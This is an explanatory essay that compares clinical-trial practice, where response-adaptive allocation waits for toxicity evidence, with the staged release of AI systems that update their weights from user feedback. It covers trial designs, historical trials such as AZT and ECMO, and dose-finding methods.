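# Should AI systems that learn from their users be released in stages, as new drugs are?

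## What is being compared?

Drug developers test a new medicine on people in stages, first on a few dozen, then on a few hundred, then on up to a few thousand. Researchers study the results from each group before they move to a larger one. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots and programs that write computer code, usually train a system, test it and release it in the form they tested. Some now let a released system keep learning from its users, so it continues to change after the tests are over.

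The comparison starts from the principle in trial statistics that researchers should use patients' responses to decide who gets which treatment only after earlier studies have shown that the treatments have low toxicity. Toxicity here means the harm a treatment does, whether or not it works.

### The phases of drug testing

Regulators call the formal steps of drug testing phases. Phase I is the first use of a drug in humans, usually in 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers, according to the US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation*. Researchers raise the dose in steps, a procedure known as dose escalation, and take each step only if the last one caused acceptably little toxicity. They learn which doses people tolerate and may glimpse a benefit, but the group is too small to establish one. Phase II tests the drug in up to several hundred patients who have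 the disease, and gives the first signs of benefit along with the common short-term side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guide *Step 3* warns that these studies are still too small to show whether the drug will be beneficial. Phase III tests whether it is, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. It provides most of the safety data and helps regulators decide on approval by judging whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Even so, a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not occur among 3,000. Phase IV comes after approval, when researchers may study other doses, other groups of patients or longer use, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Phase 4 studies*. These studies can correct earlier estimates of a drug's risks, but the public is already taking it by then.

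The numbered phases of drug testing need not run strictly in order. In guidance from 2022, the FDA describes the phase concept as "a description and not a requirement" and accepts that phases may overlap or merge. It still expects each study to build on what earlier ones found, with larger and more varied groups as knowledge of the drug grows.

Most drugs don't get through all three phases of trials. By the FDA's approximate figures, about 70% of drugs in phase I move on, as do 33% of those in phase II and 25 to 30% of those in phase III, so only six or seven of every hundred that start get through all three. Passing phase I is therefore weak evidence of how a drug will turn out. The decision to let a drug move on works as a gate, a point that a product may pass only on stated evidence.

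### Fixed and response-adaptive allocation

A trial that compares treatments needs a rule for assigning participants to them. Assignment is usually random, because this makes the groups comparable, and the rule sets the odds of receiving each treatment. Under fixed allocation, researchers choose the odds before the trial begins and keep them regardless of early results. Fixed allocation is still the most common method, according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

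Assigning patients to treatments at fixed odds can do serious harm. *New Directions in Adaptive Designs* (Rosenberger, 1996) describes a trial of whether the antiviral drug AZT keeps pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. The researchers assigned 239 women to AZT and 238 to a placebo, keeping the split even as evidence for AZT built up. When they stopped the trial early, 20 newborns in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 60 in the placebo group.

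Response-adaptive allocation is meant to reduce the number of trial patients who get a worse treatment. It adjusts the odds of assignment as results come in, so that later patients are more likely to get a treatment that seems to be doing well. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues, 2018) describes a small trial that compared a standard drug combination with two experimental ones in elderly patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The trial opened with equal odds for all three. After 24 patients, the chance of assignment to one of the experimental combinations had dropped to just over 7%, and the researchers closed that group. After 34 patients, out of a planned maximum of 75, the chance for the other had dropped to 4%, and they stopped the trial. The standard treatment had succeeded in 10 of 18 patients, and the experimental ones in 3 of 11 and 0 of 5. More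 than half the patients had received the treatment with the best results, although with groups this small some of the difference in results could be luck.

That trial counted a patient as a success only if the leukaemia went into complete remission within 50 days and the patient had no side effects outside the blood that reached the most severe non-fatal grade. The success rate, which shifted the odds of later patients getting each treatment, therefore reflected some of the harm. If the researchers had counted remission alone, a combination that cleared the leukaemia but damaged the liver would have gone to more and more patients.

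Rosenberger warns that in phase III trials a very successful treatment may also be toxic, and that where nobody has done preliminary toxicity studies, "it may not be wise to adapt early until toxicity is ruled out". Researchers without such studies could still allocate the first patients equally, and let responses change the odds of receiving each treatment only once they have enough data. Statisticians call this opening period of fixed allocation a burn-in. No trial can rule out toxicity completely, since a larger study might always find a rarer harm, so "low in toxicity" is a more usable standard.

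### How a released AI system can change

Most current AI systems run on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. After release, a system's behaviour can change in five main ways, only some of which change the weights.

1. **Within a conversation.** Everything the user has typed so far feeds into the next answer. A user who corrects a chatbot in one message may get better answers in the following ones, but the effect ends with the conversation.
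2. **Through stored memory.** The system saves notes or documents outside the network and looks them up later. A chatbot can recall a user's name this way weeks afterwards, with its weights exactly as they were.
3. **Through occasional retraining.** The developer collects feedback over weeks or months, trains a new version on it, tests that version and puts it in place of the old one. The weights change, but never while people are using the system.
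4. **Through updates every few hours.** The developer runs the same cycle much faster, on feedback that may be less than a day old. The weights change several times a day.
5. **Through continuous updating.** The weights change as feedback arrives, with no separate period of training.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning after release by whether the change takes place in the conversation, in an external store or in the weights. How often the system changes also matters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. In the usual arrangement, the developer fixes CodeBot's weights before testing, and people use that version for months until the developer tests and releases a second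 one. In the continuous arrangement, the weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion, so by month six they differ from the weights at month one and from those the evaluators tested.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe conversation and memory features as widely used, and changes to a model's weights after release as still under research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise wrote in January 2026 that deployed models did not learn from their users, and that the most advanced models did not yet have continual learning at scale. These statements fit the large general-purpose chatbots, but are less accurate for some narrower products, which companies already update from user feedback every few hours.

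Feedback learning here means changing a released system's weights based on what its users do or say. It includes retraining, updates every few hours and continuous updating. It excludes conversation and memory, partly because changes to weights are harder to undo. Someone can delete a stored document that causes trouble, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, but nobody yet knows a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a network's weights. A developer can restore an earlier version (a rollback), but this also discards everything useful the system has learned since.

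Systems that learn from feedback resemble drug trials more closely than systems that only remember individual users. In a trial with response-adaptive allocation, earlier patients' responses affect which treatments later patients are likely to receive. Feedback learning works similarly when all users share one set of weights. A programmer who accepts a suggestion on Monday helps shape what strangers see on Tuesday. A chatbot's memory of one user normally affects only that user, which is closer to a doctor adjusting a single patient's prescription. Some systems may eventually keep separate weights for each user, and these would also be less like a trial.

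Conversation and memory may still be harmful. Pacchiardi and colleagues count both as forms of learning and argue that tests at release can miss the later effects of either.

The practical difference between the kinds of feedback learning is how long a version lasts, where a version is the system between two updates of its weights. A developer who retrains the system every three months can spend weeks testing each version before anyone uses it. Updating every four hours produces 42 versions a week, so by the time a week-long test ends, the version it tested was replaced days earlier. With continuous updating, a version may last for a single exchange.

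### One question in two parts

The title question contains two questions, and they can have different answers.

The first question is whether the reason behind the principle also applies to feedback learning. In a trial, the response used to decide which treatment patients get may be a poor guide to harm, so early adaptation can send more patients to a treatment before anyone knows what it does to them. Feedback learning could carry the same danger because it is also guided by a number, the reward signal, such as thumbs-up ratings or the share of suggestions that users accept. Suppose a coding assistant learns from accepted suggestions. A programmer accepts some code because it runs, but the code contains a security flaw that nobody notices for months. The acceptance counts as a success, and the update makes the assistant more likely to suggest similar code to everyone else. To catch this,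 the developer would need a harm endpoint, a kind of harm defined and measured in advance, separately from the reward signal. Evidence is needed to establish whether real products go wrong in this way, and how often.

The second question is about the method. Drug developers apply the principle by running separate studies and deciding between them whether to continue. An AI developer could similarly release a learning system to a thousand users and then to ten thousand, deciding before each increase whether to proceed. Each period with a fixed limit on exposure would be a stage. The method might fail even if the reason for it applied in full, for example if the evidence gathered in one stage no longer described the system by the next. Or the method might be worth using as an ordinary precaution, even if the reward signal tracked harm fairly well.

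In a trial, the allocation of patients to treatments adapts while the drug stays the same, whereas feedback learning is meant to change the product itself. This difference bears on both questions. The last patient in the leukaemia trial to receive the standard combination got the same treatment as the first, so the researchers could combine their results. Drug developers do sometimes alter a product during testing, for instance by changing its formulation. Under FDA guidance, they should then provide data showing that the old and new forms are comparable, so that results from the earlier studies still count.

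Response-adaptive allocation in the strict sense is also used in computing. Robertson and colleagues note that one family of these methods, known in machine learning as Thompson sampling, has become far more popular there than in medicine. A company could use it to choose among three frozen versions of a chatbot, sending more users to whichever version earned the best ratings. Its position would be close to a trial statistician's, because it could test all three versions for harm beforehand and the results would still apply. If it instead used the ratings to update the chatbot's weights, later users would get a version that did not exist when the testing was done.

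## Why should response-driven allocation wait for evidence on toxicity?

The randomized play-the-winner rule, which the statisticians Wei and Durham introduced in 1978, is one of the simplest forms of response-adaptive allocation. It works like drawing balls from an urn. Working through the arithmetic shows both what patients gain when allocation depends on responses and how a toxic treatment can end up being given to more of them.

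### The urn

The urn holds balls of two types, A and B, one for each treatment, and starts with equal numbers of both. For each new patient, the researchers:

1. draw a ball at random and give the patient the treatment it stands for
2. put the ball back
3. record the result as a success or a failure
4. add one ball, of the same type after a success and of the other type after a failure.

The first patient is equally likely to get either treatment. As results come in, balls for the better treatment build up in the urn, so later patients become more likely to get it.

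Write pA and pB for the success rates of the two treatments, and qA and qB for their failure rates, so that qA = 1 − pA and qB = 1 − pB. In a long trial, as Rosenberger shows, the share of patients who receive treatment A approaches

qB / (qA + qB).

To see why, call this share v. An A ball goes into the urn when A succeeds, which happens for a fraction v × pA of patients, or when B fails, which happens for a fraction (1 − v) × qB. The urn settles when the balls going in have the same mix as the balls already there, so v = v × pA + (1 − v) × qB. Rearranging gives v × qA = (1 − v) × qB, so both treatments end up with the same number of failures. A treatment with a third of its rival's failure rate therefore goes to three times as many patients.

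### The AZT trial with an urn

Rosenberger applied the formula to the trial of AZT in pregnant women with HIV, which had assigned half the women to AZT and half to placebo. The calculation assumes that the true infection rates were those observed in the trial, 25% of babies in the placebo group and 8% in the AZT group. The urn would then have assigned about 24% of the women to placebo (0.08 / (0.25 + 0.08)) and the rest to AZT. About 12% of the babies would have had HIV, compared with about 17% in the actual trial.

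Rosenberger estimated that with the uneven split, the trial would have needed 18% more women to keep the same statistical power, meaning the same chance of detecting a real difference between the treatments. Robertson and colleagues explain that when results are either successes or failures, the most informative split puts more patients on the treatment whose results are harder to predict. If the two success rates total more than 100%, that is the worse treatment. At the AZT trial's rates, the split with the most power would have put about 61% of the women on placebo.

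Rosenberger calculated that there would have been seven fewer infections even with the larger sample. (Applying the 12% and the 18% to the 477 women in the real trial gives a larger reduction, of about 12.) But the formula applies to a long trial with immediate results, and doctors needed 12 weeks to diagnose HIV in a newborn and up to 24 weeks to rule it out. Rosenberger cites a simulation by Yao and Wei that allowed for this delay, in which the urn still did better than equal allocation, with minimal loss of power.

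### Where the warning comes from

Before the AZT example appeared, the statisticians Rosenberger and Lachin (1993) observed in *The use of response-adaptive designs in clinical trials* that these designs were ethically attractive at first glance but had been used very little. They concluded that the designs might suit some situations, and described conditions under which a trial might be feasible.

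Rosenberger's warning about toxicity comes in the conclusion of the 1996 paper, with no calculation behind it. The paper also has several companion cautions:

- A very small trial needs considerable care, because a few early results can dominate the allocation.
- Adaptive allocation does not suit trials whose outcomes arrive years after the last patient has joined.
- The usual formulas assume that each treatment's success rate stays constant, which may be false if later patients are healthier or sicker than earlier ones.
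- A run of early successes can leave too few people in the comparison group for long-term follow-up.
- Patients who understand the design may try to join late, when the odds of getting the better treatment are higher.

A later set of guidelines, from a 2006 book by Hu and Rosenberger, leaves toxicity out. As *A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) restates them, a design is useful if it allows standard statistical tests at the end, preserves power, randomizes every patient and reduces the expected number of treatment failures. But a design that counts only benefit could meet all these conditions while assigning most patients to a toxic drug, so low toxicity has to be a separate condition.

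### What happens when the winner is toxic

The AZT calculation includes only infections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AZT severely harmed 10% of the women who took it, while 1% of the women on placebo suffered the same harm for other reasons. Under equal allocation, 5.5% of all the women in the trial would suffer severe harm. Under the urn, about 7.8% would, because 76% of the women would be taking AZT.

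The table compares the two methods, starting from a trial of 1,000 women. The last column adds the 18% that the urn needs for equal power.

| | Equal allocation | Urn, same size | Urn, equal power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women in the trial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| Women on AZT | 500 | 758 | 894 |
| Babies with HIV | 165 | 121 | 143 |
| Women severely harmed (invented rates) | 55 | 78 | 92 |

At equal power, the urn prevents 22 infections and adds 37 cases of severe harm. Some people would accept that exchange, given how deadly HIV was for infants at the time, but nobody gets to consider it, because harm to the women has no effect on which balls go into the urn. If AZT severely harmed 30% of the women, 76% would still receive it.

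The increase in harm equals the shift in allocation multiplied by the difference in harm rates. Here the share of women on AZT rises by about 26 percentage points, and AZT's harm rate is 9 points higher, so overall harm rises by about 2.3 points. In a trial where the less effective drug was the toxic one, an equal shift would reduce severe harm from 5.5% to about 3.2%.

Adapting without toxicity data is not always worse for patients than equal allocation. The case for waiting depends on whether the treatments that work best also tend to be the harmful ones. This is a reasonable worry in medicine, especially with doses, since a higher dose may work better but may also be high enough to be toxic.

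Researchers can reduce the problem by counting harm as part of the response, as they did in the leukaemia trial. They can also base allocation on a ranked set of outcomes instead of a single response rate, as in *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026). Either approach works only for harms that researchers have thought to measure and that appear in time to affect allocation.

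Slow harms appear too late to guide adaptive allocation. *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure* says that each patient's response should ideally be available before the next patient enters the trial, but calls this unrealistic in many settings, such as cancer trials. Adaptive allocation therefore suits outcomes that researchers can observe quickly. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (Wilson, Julious and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 trials that planned to use the method and found a median observation time of 56 days. A trial might enrol 400 patients in its first year and adapt to a response that appears within eight weeks. If the drug also causes a harm that takes a year to develop, all 400 patients will have received their treatment before the first case appears. Equal allocation would not reveal the harm any sooner, but fewer patients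 would receive the drug than if early responses had shifted allocation towards it.

A burn-in helps only if it is long enough. With a burn-in of 20 patients, ten receive each treatment. If one treatment harms one patient in ten, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten who receive it will be harmed. Even a large burn-in would miss a harm that takes a year to appear, unless the researchers waited a year before adapting the allocation.

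Adaptation also shrinks the comparison group, which shows how often a harm would have happened anyway. In the AZT trial, the urn would have left about 116 women on placebo instead of 238. That would still be enough for a useful comparison, but an urn can leave far fewer.

### Twelve infants in Michigan

One of the first trials to use the urn, published in 1985, ended with only one patient in its comparison group. Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan were treating newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition in which too little blood flows through the lungs. Doctors believed that at least 80% of severely ill newborns died under conventional treatment, which relied on intensive ventilation. The new treatment was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood and returns it. Earlier studies had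 reported survival rates above 80% with ECMO, but had no comparison group treated at the same time.

According to *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989), the urn started with one ball for each treatment. The first infant received ECMO and survived, so the researchers added an ECMO ball. The second had a one-in-three chance of conventional treatment, received it and died, which added another ECMO ball. The next eight infants all received ECMO and survived. Each survival added an ECMO ball, so the chance of conventional treatment fell from one in four for the third infant to one in eleven for the tenth. The researchers had planned to treat ten infants but treated two more with ECMO. In total, all 11 infants who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died.

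The researchers had chosen the sample size to select the better treatment, calculating that ten infants would give at least a 95% chance of doing so if the survival rates differed by 40 percentage points or more. The trial selected ECMO, but it gave almost no information about how infants would have fared without it. Only one infant received conventional treatment, and that infant was the sickest in the study. Alongside the results, the journal published a report from another hospital, where all 15 infants with the condition had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

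Sceptics also feared that ECMO could cause brain haemorrhage and leave survivors severely impaired. Allocation depended only on survival, so an infant who survived ECMO with severe brain damage would have added an ECMO ball to the urn, just as one who recovered fully would. Only one infant received conventional treatment, and that infant died, so the trial could not compare later disability between the two groups.

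Ware and colleagues in Boston decided that the evidence did not justify routine use of ECMO, and ran a second trial. They randomized infants in balanced groups, but planned to stop randomizing after four deaths on either treatment and give all later infants the other. Four of the ten infants on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 survived. Ware concluded that ECMO improved survival, so the Michigan trial had picked the right treatment.

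The Boston results also show why a comparison group matters. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 infants with the severe form of the condition died at the trial's two hospitals, and the researchers planned for a 20% survival rate on conventional treatment. In the trial, 60% of the infants given that treatment survived. If the true rate had been 20%, the chance of a result that good would have been less than 1%. Records of past patients had made conventional treatment look worse than it was, and a trial that gave it to only one infant could not have corrected that impression.

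*Response-adaptive randomization* (2014) attributes the Michigan trial's failure to its small sample, the high variability of the play-the-winner rule and the choice of balls in the urn at the start. The starting balls are easy to change. If there had been ten for each treatment, the same first two results would have given the third infant a 45% chance of conventional treatment instead of 25%.

Robertson and colleagues report that response-adaptive allocation was little used in the 20 years after the trial, largely because of the controversy, and that research on the methods slowed too. In Wilson and colleagues' review, the next trials after 1985 date from 2003. However, at least one other trial took place in between, a study of the antidepressant fluoxetine that used the same urn but added a burn-in to prevent such an extreme imbalance.

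### Is adapting worthwhile when toxicity is known?

The ethical case for adapting starts with the patient about to join a trial. Random assignment is easiest to defend when doctors are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, which ethicists call equipoise. A trial's own results can end that uncertainty before the trial is over. Rosenberger argues that the equal split in the AZT trial was unethical because an infected baby had little hope of survival and the evidence for AZT was growing. Wang and Pullman (2001), in *Play-the-Winner Rule and Adaptive Designs of Clinical Trials*, go further, arguing that adaptive designs are morally required in desperate medical situations.

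These arguments concern patients inside the trial, but a trial also serves everyone who will need treatment afterwards, and a wrong or unclear answer can harm many more of them. Researchers can also protect participants by stopping a trial early, as they did with AZT, or by ending randomization after a set number of deaths, as they did in Boston. Neither method requires changing the odds of being assigned each treatment after every few patients.

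Some critics reject response-adaptive allocation for reasons unrelated to toxicity. In *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014) simulated trials of up to 200 patients in which one treatment succeeded 25% of the time and the other 35%. They allocated patients by Thompson's method, in which a patient's chance of receiving a treatment equals the current probability that it is the better one. On average, 66 more patients received the better treatment than the worse one. But in 14% of the simulated trials, the worse treatment received at least 20 more patients than the better one. This can happen when the first few patients on the better treatment happen to do poorly. Few patients then receive it, so the evidence needed to correct the mistake accumulates slowly. Randomizing the first 20 patients equally, known as a burn-in, reduced the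 figure to about 8%.

Robertson and colleagues simulated a range of designs at the same success rates. They also got about 14% for Thompson's method, but 1% or less for several others, including the play-the-winner urn. Allocating each patient by an independent coin toss gave about 7%. The criticism therefore holds for Thompson's method in a trial of this size, but not for response-adaptive allocation in general. The urn's good result also suggests that the Michigan trial's main problem was its size.

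Thall and colleagues raise two other problems. If patients who join later have a better prognosis, a treatment that received more of the later patients can look better than it is. In their simulations of two equally good treatments, trials using Thompson's method wrongly declared a winner 18% of the time, and 36% of the time when both success rates rose by 20 percentage points during the trial. The second problem is human error. In a trial of two chemotherapy treatments for sarcoma, each patient's odds of getting either treatment depended partly on their medical history, which staff often entered incorrectly. The mistakes substantially changed the odds in two of the four patient groups, though by luck they all shifted the odds towards the treatment that turned out to be better.

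Even people who design adaptive trials see limits to the method. Berry Consultants' *response adaptive randomization* calls two-treatment trials "problematic" because every patient added to one group comes out of the other, which generally makes the estimated difference less precise. A trial with several treatments can assign more patients to a promising treatment and fewer to a failing one while keeping the comparison group the same size.

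Supporters reply that a well-chosen design can help even with two treatments. In a response to critics that dates from 2011, Zhu and colleagues compared designs at the same statistical power, so that no design could look better just by giving a less reliable answer. With success rates of 20% and 35%, equal allocation needed 219 patients and led to 159 treatment failures on average. The adaptive design they favoured needed 210 patients and led to 150 failures. With rates of 30% and 60%, it reduced failures from about 37 to about 35. They call the reduction modest.

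Results from real trials are encouraging but hard to interpret. In Wilson and colleagues' review, trials with results used 22% fewer patients on average than planned, and none gave too many patients an ineffective treatment. But the reviewers measured the saving against each trial's planned maximum, not against an equal-allocation trial of the same question. Also, 85% of the 65 trials had planned other adaptations, such as stopping early or dropping treatments, which could account for much of the saving. More than half of the trials with results also reported their allocation changes inadequately.

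The size of the benefit matters for the toxicity condition because it determines what patients lose while researchers wait. In Zhu and colleagues' first comparison, a trial that never adapted would have had nine more treatment failures among about 200 patients. That is a small loss in exchange for finding out beforehand whether the likely winner causes severe harm. The infants in Michigan could have lost far more by waiting, because their doctors expected four out of five to die on the old treatment.

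## Does medicine always finish safety testing before it adapts?

Medicine usually tests a treatment's safety before letting patients' responses change who gets it. But some trials start adapting with little safety evidence, and others assess harm and benefit together from the first patient. Nearly all of these exceptions limit harm in some other way.

Adaptive trials usually come after initial safety testing. Of the 65 trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 62% were in phase II, which normally follows a phase I study. Of all 65, 88% used a burn-in and 51% restricted how far the allocation could move, which might mean guaranteeing each treatment a minimum share of patients. A burn-in is weaker evidence of caution about toxicity than an earlier safety study, because it mainly stops a few early results from dominating the allocation.

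The review excluded phase I trials, so it can't show how often they adapt to patients' responses. The reviewers explained that most early-phase trials are not randomised, and that recent reviews had found none that used response-adaptive allocation.

### How phase I adapts to harm

Phase I trials do adapt, but to toxicity. In cancer research they usually look for the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest dose with an acceptable rate of serious side effects. Researchers list in advance the side effects that count, known as dose-limiting toxicities. The oldest common method, the 3+3 rule, works like this:

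1. Give the lowest dose to three patients.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, give the next dose up to three new patients.
3. If one of them does, give the same dose to three more patients, and move up only if none of those three has one.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have one, stop. The dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose, although many versions first require six patients at that dose, with at most one affected.

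If a dose causes such a toxicity in a fraction p of patients, the chance that the trial moves up from it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is affected. The second is the chance that exactly one of them is affected and none of the next three is. A dose that harms 10% of patients passes 91% of the time, one that harms 30% passes about half the time, and one that harms 50% passes 17% of the time. A dose that harms many patients can pass because three unharmed patients are only weak evidence of safety.

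Unlike the 3+3 rule, which uses only results from the current dose, the continual reassessment method combines results from all doses. Before the trial, researchers guess the toxicity rate of each dose, say 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%, and choose a target rate, say 20%. In a simple version, the model raises every guess to the same power, a, which starts at 1. After each patient or small group, the researchers re-estimate a and choose the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. If patients suffer more harm than expected, a might fall to 0.7. The four estimates would then be 12%, 20%, 32% and 48%, so the next patient would get the second dose instead of the third. Trials usually add safeguards, such as starting at the lowest dose and never skipping a level when increasing the dose.

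Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, describe these two methods and their variants as the standard adaptive designs for finding doses. Both learn only from toxicity, so whether one patient's tumour shrinks has no effect on the next patient's dose.

Phase I trials therefore adapt when researchers know least about a drug's toxicity in people. This is consistent with Rosenberger's warning, which is about adapting to a treatment's success. In phase I, researchers proceed more cautiously after a harmful result.

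However, a drug can pass phase I and still cause harm. *Safety-Driven Response Adaptive Randomisation* (Chiaruttini, Pin and Villar, 2025) notes that many newer cancer drugs cause lasting, low-grade side effects such as fatigue, digestive trouble and skin reactions. These may not count as dose-limiting during a phase I trial's short observation period, but they can make patients reduce or stop treatment later. The lung cancer drug sotorasib went into its main trials at 960 mg. Later analyses found that 240 mg worked about as well with fewer safety problems, and the FDA required a further dose study after approval.

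### Merging phases I and II

Researchers sometimes merge phases I and II to save time and money. Cancer researchers also have an ethical reason to do so. Shen and colleagues note that people who join phase I cancer trials have often exhausted other treatments and hope to benefit from the new one.

*Bayesian Phase I/II Adaptively Randomized Oncology Trials with Combined Drugs* (Yuan and Yin, 2011) describes a merged trial for melanoma, a skin cancer, at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. It tested six combinations of two drugs, using three doses of decitabine and two doses of an interferon derivative. The researchers set a ceiling of 33% on the rate of dose-limiting toxicity and a floor of 20% on the rate at which tumours responded, and planned for up to 80 patients.

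The first 20 patients made up phase I, which started with the lowest doses of both drugs. After each patient, a statistical model estimated the probability that the current combination's toxicity was below the ceiling. If the probability was above 80%, the next patient got a more toxic combination. If it was below 45%, the next patient got a less toxic one. Otherwise the combination stayed the same. After 20 patients, three of the six combinations had at least a 45% probability of being below the ceiling, and those three advanced to the next phase.

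The remaining 60 patients were randomised among these three, with better odds of getting a combination that seemed to be working. The researchers kept checking toxicity, and would close any combination with less than a 45% chance of being under the toxicity ceiling or less than a 10% chance of meeting the response floor. They eventually selected the middle dose of decitabine with the lower dose of interferon, which had an estimated response rate of 36%. Early responses had lowered the odds of patients getting that combination, but the odds later rose.

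Twenty patients are very few for judging six combinations. The 45% threshold was also lenient, because a combination could pass even if, by the model's estimate, it was more likely than not to be too toxic. Yuan and Yin simulated a case in which the most effective combination had a response rate of 60% and a toxicity rate of 45%, well over the ceiling. That combination passed the phase I part in 68% of the simulated trials. On average, 15 of the 80 patients received it, and the design selected it as the best in 18% of trials. The design did much better when all six combinations had toxicity rates of 50% or more, stopping after treating only about nine patients on average.

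The design does rely on earlier safety work. Yuan and Yin say that researchers should investigate each drug thoroughly on its own before combining them. The highest dose of each drug in the combination is then usually no more than patients tolerated when they took it alone. The merged trial had to test what the drugs did together, which was less uncertain than the toxicity of two new drugs would have been.

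### Learning under a toxicity limit

Shen and colleagues go further and let benefit influence the dose almost from the start. Their method, Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation (SEEDA), tries to produce as many successful treatments as possible while keeping the average toxicity across the trial below a limit with high probability. It works as follows:

1. Try every dose once.
2. Estimate the toxicity of each dose from all the results so far, with a margin for uncertainty.
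3. Rule out any dose that is above the limit even after allowing for that margin.
4. From the remaining doses, choose the one with the highest plausible success rate, record the results and return to step 2.

SEEDA allows a wide margin for uncertainty early in the trial, so it keeps doses that nobody has yet shown to be unsafe. With six doses, it tries the highest one during its opening round, whatever happened at the other five. Under the 3+3 rule, by contrast, patients get a higher dose only after the one below has passed.

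In one simulation, Shen and colleagues used six doses, 900 patients and a toxicity limit of 35%. The two highest doses had true toxicity rates of 45% and 60%. SEEDA gave these doses to 17% of the patients, while a form of Thompson's method that didn't limit toxicity when allocating doses gave them to 46%. The limit prevented many overdoses, but about 155 patients still received a dose that was too toxic. Average toxicity was only about 20%, so the trial met its limit despite the high risk to those patients.

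The paper also proves that the expected number of patients on excessively toxic doses stays below a fixed bound, however large the trial is. This is reassuring for a very large trial, but a typical phase I trial might run out of patients before the method had learned enough to rule out those doses. The results come from simulations, so they don't show how SEEDA would perform with real patients.

### Making harm part of the result

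A trial can also account for harm in how it defines success. The leukaemia trial, run by Giles and colleagues, did not count remissions with severe side effects as successes. The trial began adapting early, but its design kept the chance of receiving the standard treatment at one in three while all three treatments remained. Pallmann and colleagues suggest that it could have stopped even sooner, perhaps after 26 patients instead of 34.

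This kind of endpoint counts toxicity against a treatment but sets no ceiling on it. Suppose one drug puts 80% of patients into remission and severely harms a quarter of patients, at the same rate whether or not they go into remission. It succeeds in 60% of patients, who go into remission without severe harm. A milder drug that puts 50% into remission and severely harms nobody succeeds in only 50%, so response-adaptive allocation would favour the harsher drug. Some patients might agree with that choice, but a trial with a 20% ceiling on severe harm would have ruled the drug out.

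Ranking the outcomes gives harm even less weight. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* bases allocation on comparisons between pairs of patients, looking first at benefit and using safety only to break ties. The paper applies this method to a melanoma trial of 577 patients and estimates that two or three fewer would have stopped treatment because of side effects. This was an easy case because the most effective treatment also had the fewest such side effects.

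SAFER, a trial design by Chiaruttini and colleagues, adapts to safety rather than benefit. It is for late-phase cancer trials in which side effects appear long before anyone knows how well the treatments work. After a burn-in period, patients become more likely to get the treatment that people tolerate for longer. If patients last an average of 3.5 months on the new treatment before side effects force them to reduce or stop it, compared with 1.5 months on the standard one, the target share for the new treatment is 3.5 / (3.5 + 1.5), or 70%.

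SAFER then limits the shift in allocation, using a score from 0 to 1 for the evidence that the new treatment delays the cancer's progress. A score of 0.5 favours neither treatment, and at or below it, allocation returns to an equal split. At 0.75, the simplest version moves allocation halfway from an equal split to the target, so 60% of new patients would get the better-tolerated treatment.

The brake is needed because a treatment with few side effects may not work. The design's test case was a trial of whether pyridoxine, a form of vitamin B6, could help patients tolerate the chemotherapy drug capecitabine. The cancer progressed after a median of 7.4 months in patients who took pyridoxine and 9.9 months in those who took a placebo. With only 106 patients, that difference may have been due to chance. But if pyridoxine had also reduced side effects, a design that adapted to safety data alone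 would have assigned more patients to a treatment that might have been speeding up their cancer.

Allocating patients by safety alone also reduced statistical power, the chance of correctly showing that the new treatment was not unacceptably worse. In simulated trials of about 880 patients, power fell from 80% under equal allocation to 66% when the target share was 80%. SAFER recovered power by moving back towards an equal split when the evidence of benefit was weak.

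SAFER therefore adapts to reduce harm while researchers are still learning about safety. Some safety testing still comes first, because SAFER is meant for trials that follow earlier safety studies, but that testing doesn't have to be finished before the trial adapts.

### A gate in time and a running constraint

These designs protect patients in two ways. With a gate in time, researchers must establish that a treatment is tolerable before they use patients' responses to allocate treatments. With a running constraint, they can use responses while evidence on harm is still coming in, but only to allocate treatments that currently meet a safety limit. The melanoma trial had both a gate after 20 patients and a toxicity ceiling that applied until the end.

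A gate gives people time to examine the evidence before more patients are exposed. They can notice a harm nobody listed in advance, or decide they need a longer study. But their decision depends on what they know at the time, and it assumes that later patients will receive the same treatment. This is normally true in drug trials, but not for users of a learning AI system, because the system keeps changing.

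A safety limit applied throughout a trial can catch a mistake made in the safety review before it, but someone has to define the harm, measure it and get the results quickly. In the melanoma trial, doctors could assess toxicity within two weeks, and only two patients joined each month, so each result could affect the next patient's treatment. If a harm had taken a year to appear, another 24 patients would have joined before doctors could respond to it.

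Waiting for every result before treating the next patient can make a trial impractically long. Yuan and Yin simulated this for a tumour response that took three months to assess. When they updated the allocation after every patient, the trial lasted about 13 years. Updating after every six patients cut this to three and a half years, and the number of patients who received the best combination fell only from 18.4 to 17.7. Less frequent updates can therefore shorten a trial with little loss of benefit. For a safety check, though, a larger group means more people are exposed before the next decision.

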